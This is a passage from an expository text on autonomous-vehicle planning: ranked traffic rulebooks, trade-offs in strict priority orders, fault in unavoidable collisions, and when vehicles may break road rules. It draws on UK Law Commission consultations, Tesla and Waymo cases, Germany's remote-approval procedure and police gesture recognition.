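Censi and colleagues illustrate the method with a vehicle whose lane is partly blocked. It has four possible trajectories. In *a*, it stays in its lane and the obstacle blocks it. In *b*, it stays in its lane and squeezes past. In *c* and *d*, it crosses the lane boundary and leaves plenty of room, but *d* takes a longer way round. For simplicity, the first three rules have scores of only 0 or 1:

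| Rule | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not get blocked | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep in lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep clear of the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the path short | shortest | second | third | longest |

The rule against getting blocked ranks highest and the rule about path length ranks lowest. Suppose lane keeping ranks above clearance. Trajectory *a* comes last because it alone breaks the top rule. Of the other three, only *b* stays in its lane, so it comes first. Trajectories *c* and *d* score the same on every rule except path length, so *c*, which is shorter, ranks above *d*. From best to worst, the order is *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*.

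If clearance ranks above lane keeping, *c* and *d* move ahead of *b*, making the order *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*. The team tried both rankings with the planner for a Renault Zoe research car. With lane keeping first, the planned path stayed in the lane and passed close to a stationary vehicle. With clearance first, the path crossed the lane boundary to leave more room.

Now suppose nobody has ranked these two rules against each other. The software can still establish that *b* is better than *a*, and that *c* is better than *d*, which is better than *a*. But it cannot compare *b* with *c* or *d*. Trajectory *b* breaks the clearance rule more badly than *c* does, and *c* breaks the lane-keeping rule more badly than *b* does, and neither makes up for this on a higher-ranked rule. Since *a* and *d* are each worse than some other trajectory, the choice is between *b* and *c*.

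Censi and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a shared rulebook can set the important priorities and leave the details to each manufacturer. Here, however, the detail is whether the vehicle crosses a lane boundary. If the boundary is a solid line, one manufacturer's vehicles might break the law by crossing it where another's would pass uncomfortably close to the obstacle, and both would comply with the rulebook. A planner must also produce a single trajectory, so the developer has to complete the ranking somehow.

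Censi and colleagues describe three ways to complete a rulebook without reversing any preference it already contains. A developer can rank a previously unranked pair of rules, combine rules of equal rank into one score, such as a weighted sum, or add a new rule at the bottom. Adding a rule anywhere else can overturn earlier results. This limits their idea of starting with an international rulebook and adding local rules for each country. A local duty to wait behind a stopped school bus would presumably need to rank above passenger comfort, so the developer would have to test the old scenarios again after adding it.

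### Relaxing the least important rules first

In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), from Boston University and Motional, rank every rule relative to every other. They sort the rules into classes and put the classes in a single order from top to bottom. Rules in the same class have equal rank.

An earlier version of the work, *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021), gives an example in which collision avoidance ranks highest, lane keeping and the speed limit share the middle class, and comfort ranks lowest. One trajectory breaks the collision rule, so it loses to two others whose most serious violations are in the middle class. Their worst violation scores in that class are 0.35 and 0.4, so the trajectory with 0.35 wins. Because only the worst score in a class counts at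 this stage, a trajectory with 0.35 on both rules would beat one with 0.4 on one rule and 0 on the other.

The team's controller uses the order to decide which rules to relax. It first looks for a trajectory that meets every rule. If there is none, it lets the vehicle break the rules in the lowest class, while enforcing all the others and keeping the violations small. If that fails, it relaxes only the next class up, then both classes together, and so on up the order. With three classes, there are at most eight combinations to try. Censi and colleagues expect a full set of traffic rules to have a dozen or so priority groups, and twelve groups would give up to 4,096 combinations.

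Xiao and colleagues tested the controller in simulation with eight rules. Clearance from pedestrians had the highest priority and a minimum speed had the lowest. Lane keeping and comfort shared the priority class just above minimum speed. All scores ranged from 0 to 1.

In the first scene, a parked car jutted into the lane, another car was driving in the next lane and a pedestrian stood nearby. The required clearances grew with speed, so the vehicle could not keep them while meeting the minimum speed. The controller relaxed the minimum speed and the vehicle passed slowly, scoring 0.539 on that rule and zero on the rest. A second scene, with two parked cars and more pedestrians, ended similarly, with a score of 0.646.

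In the third scene, a pedestrian had just got out of a parked car. The vehicle stopped behind the car and stayed there. This was correct under the ranking, because stopping broke only the lowest rule, while going round would have broken the higher-ranked rule on lane keeping. The team considered this undesirable and relaxed the lane-keeping rule by hand. The vehicle then got past with a lane-keeping score of just 0.058. They suggest ranking a new rule about reaching the destination above lane keeping, but did not test this. In the example by Censi and colleagues, the rule against getting blocked serves this purpose.

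These results also assume that the controller is given everyone's future positions. When the team limited the controller's view to 20 m, the vehicle stopped behind the parked cars in all three scenes. It got past them in the first two only after the team moved the parked cars slightly. Even then, it scored worse on minimum speed than with full information, at 0.62 against 0.44 in the first scene and 0.72 against 0.53 in the second. Each control step took about 0.9 seconds to compute, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 12.5 m. The software ran in Matlab, and the team expects faster solvers to cut the computation time considerably.

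### Rankings that change with the situation

A single order of priority may not suit every situation. An ambulance on a call may need to drive against the flow of traffic, which would be a poor choice for a taxi. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) offer a way to adjust the order without starting again. They collected 19 driving rules, which allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders, and sorted them into seven groups. If the groups are ranked in a single sequence, only 5,040 orders remain.

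The groups cover immediate safety, staying on the correct part of the road, margins that make traffic safer and smoother, precautions against future dangers, predictability to others, progress, and comfort. For an ambulance on duty, a developer can move progress above staying on the correct part of the road. In dense traffic, where hesitation confuses other drivers, predictability can move up. If the brakes are weak, safety margins and precautions become more important.

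Chang and colleagues tested their default order against people's judgement, using 92 driving scenarios in which people had compared pairs of trajectories. They left out progress and comfort because of limits in the data. The rulebook agreed with the human preference in 80.9% of cases. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method trained on such preferences, reached 82.3%. Individual people agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time, so neither method could have done much better.

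When the team chose a separate order for each scenario, always keeping immediate safety at the top, agreement rose to between 85% and 86%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the team seems to have chosen each order using the same preferences it then used to score the result. A vehicle in a new situation would not have those preferences, so it would need a rule for deciding which order applies, and that rule could be wrong. For example, a vehicle that mistook a quiet street for dense traffic would drive with the wrong priorities even if it perceived every road user correctly.

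The details of a rule can matter as well as its rank. Chang and colleagues' default rule required the whole vehicle to be on the correct side of the road. When they required this only of the vehicle's centre point, the rulebook's ranking changed for 69 pairs of trajectories and agreement fell by about two percentage points.

### A tiny gain against a large loss

Under a strict ranking, no violation of a lower rule, however large, can outweigh even a tiny violation of a higher one. Xiao and colleagues came across an example when they used their method to judge a trajectory that they had drawn by hand for the scene with the pedestrian getting out of the car. The software compared it with an alternative of its own:

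| Rule, from higher to lower priority | Drawn by hand | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance from moving vehicles | 0.01 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| Minimum speed | 0 | 0.742 |

The alternative won because of the 0.01. Going roughly by the formulas in the earlier paper, a car would score about 0.75 on the last rule if it drove the whole way at a quarter of the minimum speed. It would score about 0.01 on the first rule if, for the whole journey, its gap on one side was too small by about 2% of the gap required at top speed. If that required gap were 1.5 m, the shortfall would be less than 3 cm. So the ranking in effect makes the vehicle crawl past the parked car to gain a few centimetres of clearance.

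One remedy is a tolerance. If any score below 0.02 counts as zero, the two trajectories tie on clearance, and the one drawn by hand wins on lane keeping. The tolerance must apply to each score separately. It is tempting to treat two trajectories as tied whenever their scores differ by less than 0.02, but this can send the comparison round in a circle. Suppose three trajectories have these scores:

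| Rule | *p* | *q* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 0 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| Lower | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Trajectories *p* and *q* tie on the higher rule, so *q* beats *p* on the lower one. Trajectories *q* and *r* also tie on the higher rule, and *r* beats *q* on the lower one. But *p* and *r* differ by 0.03 on the higher rule, so *p* beats *r*. There is no best trajectory, because each one loses to another.

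Another remedy is to put clearance and minimum speed in the same class, so that the planner can trade one against the other. In the example, the worst score in that class would be 0.01 for the hand-drawn trajectory and 0.742 for the alternative. But the planner could also accept a clearance score of 0.5 to avoid a minimum-speed score of 0.6, which might mean passing dangerously close to another vehicle to keep moving.

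It seems better to split the clearance rule in two. The distance at which a collision becomes likely would stay near the top of the ranking, and the extra margin that makes a pass comfortable would rank lower, where it can be weighed against progress. Chang and colleagues similarly separate collisions from safety margins. The developer still has to decide where one distance ends and the other begins, and the ranking within each part is as strict as before.

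The problem also affects anyone who uses a ranking to judge a vehicle's driving. In Xiao and colleagues' method, a trajectory fails if the software can find one that is even slightly better. They acknowledge that this could fail too many trajectories and propose a "provisional pass" for cases that need a closer look.

### Who should set the order

Censi and colleagues argue that national and global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability. Governments should develop these regulations after an informed public debate, and manufacturers could then decide the remaining priorities. Censi and colleagues consider almost every priority open to discussion, except that human safety comes first.

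The case for public rules is strong where a ranking distributes risk among road users. A developer that ranks clearance from cyclists below progress makes its passengers' journeys quicker by putting cyclists at greater risk, and the cyclists have no say. It would also be hard to justify two makes of vehicle treating the same pedestrian differently. But a regulator cannot foresee every interaction between 200 rules, and mistakes like the one that kept the vehicle behind the parked car would take longer to correct under a fixed national order.

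To control the result, a regulator would have to set the thresholds and violation scores for the most important rules as well as the ranking. Suppose it required only that clearance rank above lane keeping, so that *c* should beat *b* in the blocked lane. A manufacturer could lower its clearance threshold until *b* no longer broke the clearance rule. Then *b* would win under either ranking, and the vehicle would squeeze past as before. Censi and colleagues suggest that manufacturers learn this threshold from local driving data.

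Developers could also learn the order of the rules from people's preferences, as Chang and colleagues did for individual scenarios, though they warn that this is difficult. Popular choices may also be unlawful. One of their examples is a Tesla that drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, in effect putting comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. Many passengers might have preferred that, but their preference would not make it legal. Whether developers should allow such routine violations is a separate question.

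### Choosing the collision for which the vehicle is not at fault

The most contentious ranking in the paper by Censi and colleagues places the rule against collisions that are the vehicle's fault above the rule against collisions that others cause. For example, a vehicle that cannot avoid a collision might have to either stay in its lane and hit what is in front of it or swerve into the other lane and hit an oncoming vehicle. Under this ranking, the vehicle stays in its lane, because the collision would be its fault if it swerved.

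The team tested this with the planner for their research car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 m/s. The vehicle in the car's own lane was on the wrong side of the road. To make a collision unavoidable, the team limited braking to 3.5 m/s², less than half of what a car can manage in an emergency. The violation score was the car's speed at impact.

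When collisions counted equally whether or not the car was at fault, the planner swerved into the other lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to brake. When avoiding at-fault collisions took priority, it stayed in lane and hit the vehicle that was on the wrong side. This avoided fault but made the impact somewhat harder. By a simple calculation, the car would hit a vehicle 12 m ahead at about 4.1 m/s, and one extra metre of braking would reduce this to 3.4 m/s.

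A reasonable argument for this is that the driver in the other lane has done nothing wrong, and swerving would shift the danger onto them. People seem to care about who is at fault. In one scenario examined by Chang and colleagues, several pedestrians walked close to the vehicle. The default rulebook favoured an evasive lane change, but most people preferred the vehicle to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem.

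However, strictly ranking fault above injury takes the argument too far. If any collision that is the vehicle's fault is worse than any collision that is someone else's, the vehicle should accept a severe crash with a wrong-way driver to avoid scraping a parked car. Ranking injury above fault would prevent this, but fault would then matter only when two trajectories had exactly the same injury score, which will almost never happen. To give fault some influence, a developer would have to sort injuries into broad grades and use fault only to choose between trajectories in the same grade.

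Also, courts decide fault afterwards, with evidence and time to consider it, whereas the planner has to estimate it in a fraction of a second. That estimate may not protect the company from a claim. According to Prakken, when two motor vehicles collide in the Netherlands, only a perfect driver can fully escape liability. A court could still ask why the vehicle had not braked earlier.

Prakken found hardly any Dutch cases in which a driver had to choose between two collisions. In the closest case, a roe deer ran onto the road at night, and the driver swerved into the left lane and hit another car. The Supreme Court held that nobody could expect the driver to choose a real risk of serious harm to himself. That reasoning might not apply to an empty robotaxi, because it has no occupants to protect.

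Prakken concludes that developers should spend less effort on such dilemmas and more on careful driving that avoids them. Dutch courts also mostly consider whether the driver was careful in this way. The experiment with the two vehicles supports his conclusion. With the same weak brakes, a car travelling at 8 m/s (29 km/h) instead of 9.5 m/s would have stopped about half a metre short of the vehicle in its lane.

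## Whether a vehicle should ever be programmed to break a rule

A rulebook helps a planner choose the least serious violation when every trajectory breaks some rule. Often, though, a careful human driver would break a rule even when a lawful option exists. On a narrow street, for example, a driver may put two wheels on the pavement to let an ambulance past, although driving on the pavement is an offence. A developer has to decide in advance whether its vehicles will do the same, and a regulator has to decide whether to allow it.

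The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission are public bodies that recommend legal reforms. In a 2018 consultation paper, they asked whether an automated vehicle should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit, or edge forward among pedestrians who might be hurt if they didn't move.

### Three possible policies

Under a policy of strict compliance, the vehicle never breaks a traffic rule on purpose. The best argument for this is that a developer has no authority to set aside a law that binds everyone else. A person who drives at 34 mph in a 30 mph zone decides for one journey, but a developer who permits it decides for every vehicle in the fleet. The research centre Transport Systems Catapult warned that any tolerance would become the new limit as manufacturers tried to make their products attractive, according to the analysis of responses published in 2019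 by the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart. Strict compliance also gives pedestrians some certainty, because they do not have to watch for vehicles swerving onto the pavement.

A less strict policy allows violations only to avoid a crash. Traffic rules exist largely to prevent injuries, so obeying one defeats its purpose if someone is injured as a result. The Law Commissions imagined a child running into the road too suddenly for a vehicle to stop, next to a pavement that appears empty. Swerving onto the pavement would break the Highways Act 1835, but they thought no prosecutor would bring a case, and a human driver who failed to swerve might even be guilty of careless or dangerous driving. Some developers disagreed, arguing that a vehicle that braked and kept to the rules would have done its duty. One person compared it to a tram, which nobody expects to leave the rails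 to avoid someone on the track. The comparison is weak because a tram cannot swerve, and a 2018 United Nations resolution calls for automated vehicles to tolerate other people's errors safely.

The most permissive policy gives automated vehicles the tolerance that careful human drivers receive in practice. Its supporters can point out that legislators could write short, blunt rules because police and prosecutors would apply them with discretion. A vehicle that follows only the text therefore obeys a stricter law than anyone around it. Prakken gives the example of driving a few miles per hour over the limit in a queue of cars doing the same, which he considers illegal but socially acceptable.

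However, police and prosecutors exercise this discretion afterwards, case by case. The Crown Prosecution Service told the Law Commissions that tolerances relate to enforcement and do not permit anyone to drive above the speed limit. A developer who builds a tolerance into the software is treating occasional leniency as a standing permission, which no legislature has granted.

The responses to the consultation were divided:

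| May an automated vehicle... | Responses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| mount the pavement for an emergency vehicle? | 124 | 56% in favour |
| mount the pavement to avoid a collision? | 124 | 52% in favour |
| mount the pavement to keep traffic moving? | 124 | 37% in favour |
| exceed the speed limit within accepted tolerances? | 123 | about half in favour |
| edge forward among pedestrians? | 125 | about 60 strongly against, about 30 in favour |

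These are the views of the companies, lawyers, safety groups and individuals who chose to reply, so they show which arguments these respondents found persuasive but do not measure public opinion.

### Mounting the pavement

Even for human drivers, British law is unclear about when driving on a footpath is allowed. The Law Commissions explain that the Road Traffic Act 1988 forbids it but excuses a driver who does so to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. The 1835 Act, which covers England and Wales, contains no explicit exception. The Highway Code advises drivers letting an emergency vehicle through to "avoid mounting the kerb" but does not forbid it. Prosecutors seldom bring such cases, so courts have said little about how far the emergency exception extends, and developers have few decisions from which to derive a rule.

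Several safety groups opposed any swerving. Transport Systems Catapult expected that swerving would very rarely be the best response on roads with a 30 mph limit. It also warned that the vehicle's sensors might not cover the pavement well enough, and that people could step out of buildings or gardens. Another respondent said that hitting the kerb could burst a tyre and make the vehicle lose control. PACTS, a road safety body that advises Parliament, said that pedestrians, unlike the people in the vehicle, have nothing to protect them in a collision. Others, including insurers and injury lawyers, said that a vehicle should have the same options as a human driver.

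Speed seems to matter more than the reason for leaving the road. The Confederation of Passenger Transport, which represents bus and coach operators, told the Law Commissions that no vehicle should mount the pavement at more than about 5 km/h. At that speed, a vehicle braking at 4 m/s² stops in about 25 cm, plus the distance it covers while reacting, so it can make room for an ambulance with little danger to anyone. A vehicle that swerves onto the pavement at 50 km/h endangers anyone its sensors have missed. A developer could reasonably allow the slow manoeuvre and forbid the fast one, but would have to accept that in a very rare case the vehicle will hit a child it could have avoided by swerving.

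Some respondents wanted a person in the vehicle to decide, taking over when an ambulance needed to pass. That would not work in an empty robotaxi. Volvo suggested limiting where vehicles operate. If the software cannot resolve the conflicts that arise on a pavement, pavements should be outside the conditions for which the developer designed it.

### Exceeding the speed limit

An American experiment that the Law Commissions describe suggests that even a speed limit is not easy to follow strictly. Researchers asked a person to drive at the speed limit for just over an hour and recorded the speed. They then gave the data to 52 programmers and asked each to write a program that counted the violations. Some programmers had to apply the letter of the law, some its intent, and others received more detailed guidelines. The programs found between 0 and 932 violations. Much of the difference came from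 how the programmers treated small excesses and how they decided when one offence had ended and another had begun.

Even a policy of never speeding needs to define speeding. PACTS, which argued for strict compliance, accepted that a vehicle might briefly exceed the limit by a small amount because of a change in gradient.

Police guidance in Britain is more lenient, generally reserving fixed penalties for speeds at least 10% plus 2 mph above the limit, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone and 79 mph on a 70 mph motorway. The transport researcher Phil Goodwin told the Law Commissions that such tolerances allow for inaccurate old speedometers and short lapses of attention. Neither reason applies to software that measures the vehicle's speed continuously and doesn't get distracted.

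Motorists were more relaxed about letting automated vehicles exceed the speed limit within the police tolerance. The RAC, a motoring organisation, polled 2,201 people on its panel in January 2019 and found 85% in favour if this was in the interests of safety, 75% if it prevented very sharp braking at a lower limit, and 68% if it helped traffic flow. The panel consisted of motorists, though, and much of the added risk falls on pedestrians and cyclists.

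That risk is easy to underestimate. Suppose two identical cars, one travelling at 30 mph and the other at 35, start to brake equally hard at the same point. The second car is still moving at 18 mph when it reaches the place where the first stops, however good their brakes are.

The safety argument for speeding usually involves overtaking. The consultancy Amey described an automated vehicle passing a lorry travelling at 56 mph on a two-lane motorway when it detects a broken-down lorry ahead in its own lane. If the vehicle is doing 70 mph and has to gain another 30 m on the moving lorry before it can pull in, it will travel 150 m first. If it could jump instantly to 79 mph, it would need 103 m. But emergency braking at 8 m/s² would stop it from 70 mph in 61 m, so braking is the better option unless it would cause a crash from behind.

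The answer changes if the vehicle is nearly past and needs to gain only 10 m. It would then travel 50 m at 70 mph or 34 m at 79 mph, both less than its stopping distance. If the obstacle is 40 m away, speeding could prevent a crash. These figures overstate the benefit of speeding because no car accelerates instantly. PACTS answers that a vehicle should avoid such situations, for example by not overtaking when it cannot see far enough ahead. That seems right as a design goal, but a rule that let the vehicle briefly exceed the limit in the rare remaining cases would do little harm.

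### Does strict compliance harm traffic?

Some respondents feared that a few vehicles travelling exactly at the limit would hold up everyone else, or even cause crashes. Transport Canada, the country's transport ministry, told the Law Commissions that differences in speed between vehicles heading the same way can be a significant factor in speed-related collisions. It therefore thought regulators could arguably let automated vehicles exceed the limit by perhaps 5 to 10 km/h in mixed traffic.

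The insurer Zurich cited the A9 in Scotland, where safety improved after the speed limit for heavy lorries rose from 40 to 50 mph. This example does not show that vehicles should break a limit, because the lorries were obeying the new limit. The authorities also introduced average-speed cameras at about the same time, so the higher limit may not explain the improvement.

None of these responses includes data on what happens when automated vehicles obey the law among humans who do not. About 22% of the vehicles in the German motorway recordings discussed earlier exceeded a speed limit at some point, so this mismatch would be common, but the recordings do not show whether a compliant vehicle would cause more crashes. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its driverless cars had been in fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. These cars generally keep to the speed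 limit, so compliance is unlikely to make them much more dangerous overall. But they differ from human drivers in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of compliance, and it does not measure delays to other road users.

People sometimes cite the Google car that police stopped for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone as evidence against strict compliance. The car would have delayed a driver stuck behind it by about 47 seconds per mile. Google had capped its speed as a general precaution, not in response to a hazard on that road, so the exception for safe operation probably did not apply. The officer spoke to the people in the car about impeding traffic but did not issue a ticket.

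At 35 mph, the car would have complied with both the speed limit and the rule against impeding traffic. The case shows that a developer cannot guarantee lawful driving by choosing the most cautious option, but it does not support breaking a rule.

### Edging forward among pedestrians

In a crowded shopping street, a driver may creep forward so that people move aside. If an automated vehicle always waits for a clear path, people may learn that they can safely step in front of it. The Law Commissions cite a trial in which pedestrians deliberately obstructed automated minibuses about once every three hours.

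Charles Fox, who studies such encounters using game theory, takes this argument furthest. He told the Law Commissions that a vehicle must pose a credible threat of hitting people, or of imposing some other penalty on them, to make any progress. If everyone knows that it is perfectly safe, they will take priority over it every time. The vehicle would almost never carry out the threat, but he thinks its software must include some small probability of doing so.

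Many respondents were appalled. They pointed out that a blind or deaf person might not notice the vehicle, and that someone in a wheelchair might be unable to move quickly. The Law Commissions had already raised the case of people gathered round a casualty in the road, which a human driver recognises more easily than software does.

Waymo's record is hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic prediction. Its vehicles evidently make progress, since they provided more than four million rides in California in a single quarter of 2026, many of them in busy cities. Most pedestrians presumably don't want to block a car, and those who do may not trust it to stop.

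Developers can also let a vehicle edge forward without accepting a risk that it will hit someone. Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy, distinguished between moving forward to encourage people to give way and deliberately making contact, which it thought unlikely ever to be acceptable. At 1 m/s, a slow walking pace, a vehicle that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about 43 cm. If it keeps half a metre clear, it can advance as people move and stop when they do not. Someone determined to block the vehicle can still do so, and an operator may then have to send another vehicle or call for help, but this is a much smaller drawback than programming in a chance of injury.

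### What followed in Britain

Respondents to the consultation did not agree on the three cases, and the final report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022) by the Law Commission of England and Wales and Scottish Law Commission, does not settle them. It recommends that the government set up a forum in which developers, regulators and others discuss how road rules should apply to automated driving. The forum would advise on changes but could not make them. Of the 75 people and organisations that answered a question about the forum, 71 were in favour.

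The model was Singapore, where a working group of developers and regulators has an independent chair. Singapore's 2019 guidance is close to a public rulebook. According to the Law Commissions, it puts safety first and traffic flow second, and discusses cases such as crossing double white lines to pass an illegally parked car.

The Law Commissions rejected a complete digital code because nobody can foresee every situation. Mobileye, which develops driving technology, disagreed. It argued that its own formal safety model could be the basis for such a code, and that vehicles should be free to break road rules when doing so is safe and avoids a collision.

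Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle drives "legally" if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This test does not require strict compliance, but it does not explicitly permit breaking rules either. Its wording suits occasional mistakes better than planned violations. If software always mounts the kerb for an ambulance, the developer knows that it will commit the infraction whenever the situation arises, even if that is rare. The Act leaves much of the detail to a statement of safety principles, on which the government sought evidence in 2025.

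### What Tesla and Waymo did

Tesla provides the clearest example of a company deciding to break a rule. Its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software, which required a human driver to supervise it, could drive slowly through a junction with stop signs on every approach without stopping. According to Tesla's 2022 recall report to NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, the car did this only if it was travelling at no more than 5.6 mph, the roads had limits of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.

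This is about as careful a version of the human habit as an engineer could write. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries, but NHTSA considered that failing to stop could increase the risk of a crash. After two meetings with the agency in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars and disable the feature with a software update. The feature's conditions depended on the car detecting everyone nearby, and a full stop gives the software and the supervising driver more time to notice anyone they missed.

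In October 2025 Tesla added a driving style called "Mad Max", with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than its existing "Hurry" setting. NHTSA said that it was gathering information from the company and that the person behind the wheel remained responsible for obeying traffic law. In an automated vehicle, where no human driver holds that responsibility, a setting that leads to speeding would be a decision by the developer, the passenger or both. The International Underwriting Association, an insurers' body, had already said in its response to the Law Commissions that a vehicle should not exceed the speed limit at its user's request.

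The same month, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the software had run red lights or driven against traffic. Those reports do not show that Tesla intended the behaviour.

The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that Waymo's cars in San Francisco had become noticeably more assertive, and a Waymo manager said that the company needed this to expand in such a busy city. Assertive driving can be lawful. A vehicle that takes its turn promptly at a junction is using a right it already has, and this may remove much of the delay that people blame on strict compliance. A regulator should therefore ask a company which limits, such as the speed limit and the minimum distance from cyclists, stay fixed when it makes its vehicles more assertive.

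### Stopping to ask a human: the German procedure

Germany has a procedure for when a vehicle cannot proceed without breaking a rule, set out in a 2021 law on vehicles that drive without a human driver in approved areas. According to the Library of Congress (2021), Section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act requires the vehicle's equipment to be able to comply with traffic regulations independently and, in certain situations, bring the vehicle into a minimal-risk state.

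One of those situations arises when the vehicle could continue only by breaking road traffic law. The definition recommended by a committee of the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament, requires the vehicle to stop in the safest possible place and switch on its hazard lights. The vehicle then proposes possible manoeuvres to its "technical supervisor", a person who may be in a distant control centre, and sends the data needed to assess the situation. The supervisor may approve a manoeuvre only if the data are good enough to judge it and it would not endanger traffic.

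The vehicle, not the supervisor, carries out the approved manoeuvre. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists "no remote driving" among the principles of the law. The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre, but if it would endanger anyone, the vehicle must not carry it out and must remain in, or return to, the minimal-risk state.

The conditions for approval cover information and safety, but not whether approval makes an otherwise unlawful manoeuvre lawful. They could be read as implying that it does, since the procedure would otherwise be pointless. A narrower reading is that the supervisor may approve only what some other exception already permits.

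Encoding the exceptions that courts already accept reduces the number of cases in which a vehicle would have to break a rule. German courts, for example, allow a vehicle to cross a solid line to pass an obstacle such as a broken-down lorry. If the developer has encoded that exception, the vehicle can pass the lorry without breaking a rule or needing approval. If the software contains only the literal ban, the vehicle has to stop, propose crossing the line and wait for the supervisor to check that the lorry is really an obstacle and approve the manoeuvre. Many requests of this kind would suggest that the developer's rules lack exceptions, and the developer could identify the missing ones from the log of approvals.

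The procedure of referring a potential violation to a person does not work when a child runs into the road, because nobody can assess a proposal in half a second. German law in effect leaves such emergencies to the software. Section 1e separately requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm, with human life as the highest priority.

The main drawback of waiting for a supervisor is that the vehicle becomes an obstacle too. German rules require the operator to clear a vehicle in the minimal-risk state from the road without delay. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asks in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) for a workable reading of this duty, in line with the rules for conventional vehicles. The length of the wait depends partly on how quickly a supervisor answers. Waymo's remote operators in California stepped in about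 1,760 times a day in the third quarter of 2026, so a large company can evidently handle many requests. However, that figure covers every kind of help, not just decisions about traffic rules.

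## Obeying police officers, emergency crews and temporary signs

A vehicle may lawfully cross a solid line when a police officer waves it across, so its developer does not have to decide whether it should deliberately break the law. But the software has to recognise the instruction, often within a few seconds, and apply it no more widely than the officer meant.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act requires road users to follow instructions from authorised officials such as police officers. Under Article 82 of the lower traffic regulation, officials may give these instructions by speech or gesture but must be identifiable as officials. Under Article 84, the instructions take priority over traffic rules and signs, which in Dutch law include traffic lights and road markings. In Prakken's example, an officer orders a car to stop at a junction, where Article 14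 forbids drivers to block the way. The driver must still stop, because the officer's order overrides Article 14.

Collenette and colleagues found a similar order of priority in Britain's Highway Code, though the Code never states it outright. People directing traffic come first, then temporary signs, permanent signs and everyday rules. The team did not build this order into RoTRA, its advisory software, so a car that reported both a red light and an officer waving it through could receive contradictory advice.

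An officer's authority presumably does not extend to making a vehicle hit someone. If an officer waves a vehicle on just as a cyclist rides into its path, the duty to obey the officer conflicts with the ban on causing danger. In Dutch law both are in the same statute, so the principle that a statute outranks a regulation does not determine which prevails. The vehicle's planner can avoid the conflict by treating the wave as an instruction to go once the way is clear, which is almost certainly what the officer means.

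### From a wave to a trajectory

The software first has to detect the person directing traffic. Prakken cites a 2014 account of Google's cars, whose software detected pedestrians only as moving, column-shaped blurs of pixels and could not have picked out an officer at the roadside waving for traffic to stop. Vehicles have improved since then. The vehicle that prompted Waymo's November 2026 recall was following an officer's directions until something blocked its view.

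Police can also give instructions from a vehicle. Under Article 83 of the Dutch rules, drivers must stop when a police vehicle shows a red lamp or the word "STOP". Officers can also slow a whole motorway by driving in front of the traffic. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, describes a November 2026 video of a Waymo vehicle on the I-280 freeway in San Francisco. The vehicle sped past other traffic and came dangerously close to a California Highway Patrol car that was trying to break up the traffic. It then appeared to try to pass the patrol cars, and at one point switched on its indicator. The highway patrol had not commented, and the article gives no explanation from Waymo. The planner may have treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles to overtake.

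Next, the software has to determine whether the person has authority to direct traffic. A uniform, a reflective vest, a patrol car with flashing lights and a position in the middle of the road all count as evidence, but cyclists and delivery workers wear reflective vests too. Some people outside the police are also entitled to direct traffic. For example, California's rules for driverless lorries cover directions from police, firefighters, ambulance crews and "traffic control personnel".

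Software commonly reads a gesture by reducing the person to a skeleton of joints and classifying how the joints move. A single image is often not enough, because a raised hand may be a signal to stop or the start of a wave. If the software classifies ten images a second and gets 95% of them right, it makes a mistake every two seconds on average. Taking the majority answer over the last second removes most isolated mistakes but delays the response to a new gesture by about half a second. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels 7 m in that time.

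Accuracy alone is a poor measure of safety. Suppose two programs each classify 100 "stop" gestures and 100 "go" gestures, and each makes ten mistakes, so both are 95% accurate. The first misreads only "go" gestures as "stop", which makes the vehicle wait unnecessarily. The second misreads only "stop" gestures as "go", so the vehicle could hit the people the officer is protecting. Accuracy also depends on the mix of test images. If the officer makes no gesture in 90% of them, a program that always answers "no gesture" will be 90% accurate. Evaluators should check how often a system makes each kind of mistake, and whether the test included officers, uniforms and lighting that were absent from the training data.

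The software also has to decide whether an officer's gesture is meant for its own vehicle. An officer at a junction directs several streams of traffic in turn, and the same pose can mean "stop" to drivers in front of the officer and "go" to drivers at the side. Watching the car ahead helps somewhat, but if the officer lets three cars through and then stops the automated vehicle behind them, copying the car ahead would make it go when it should stop.

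Once the software has read the instruction, it should suspend only the rules that the instruction displaces. For an officer who waves a vehicle through a red light, an engineer could write two formulas in the temporal logic introduced earlier:

G ( red light ∧ at stop line ∧ ¬ waved through ⇒ stopped )

G ( waved through ∧ way clear ⇒ F within 5 s ( moving ) )

The first formula lets the vehicle pass the red light. The second requires it to go, because the law requires drivers to obey an officer. Five seconds is an arbitrary choice. The speed limit and the duty to give way to pedestrians stay in force because neither formula mentions them.

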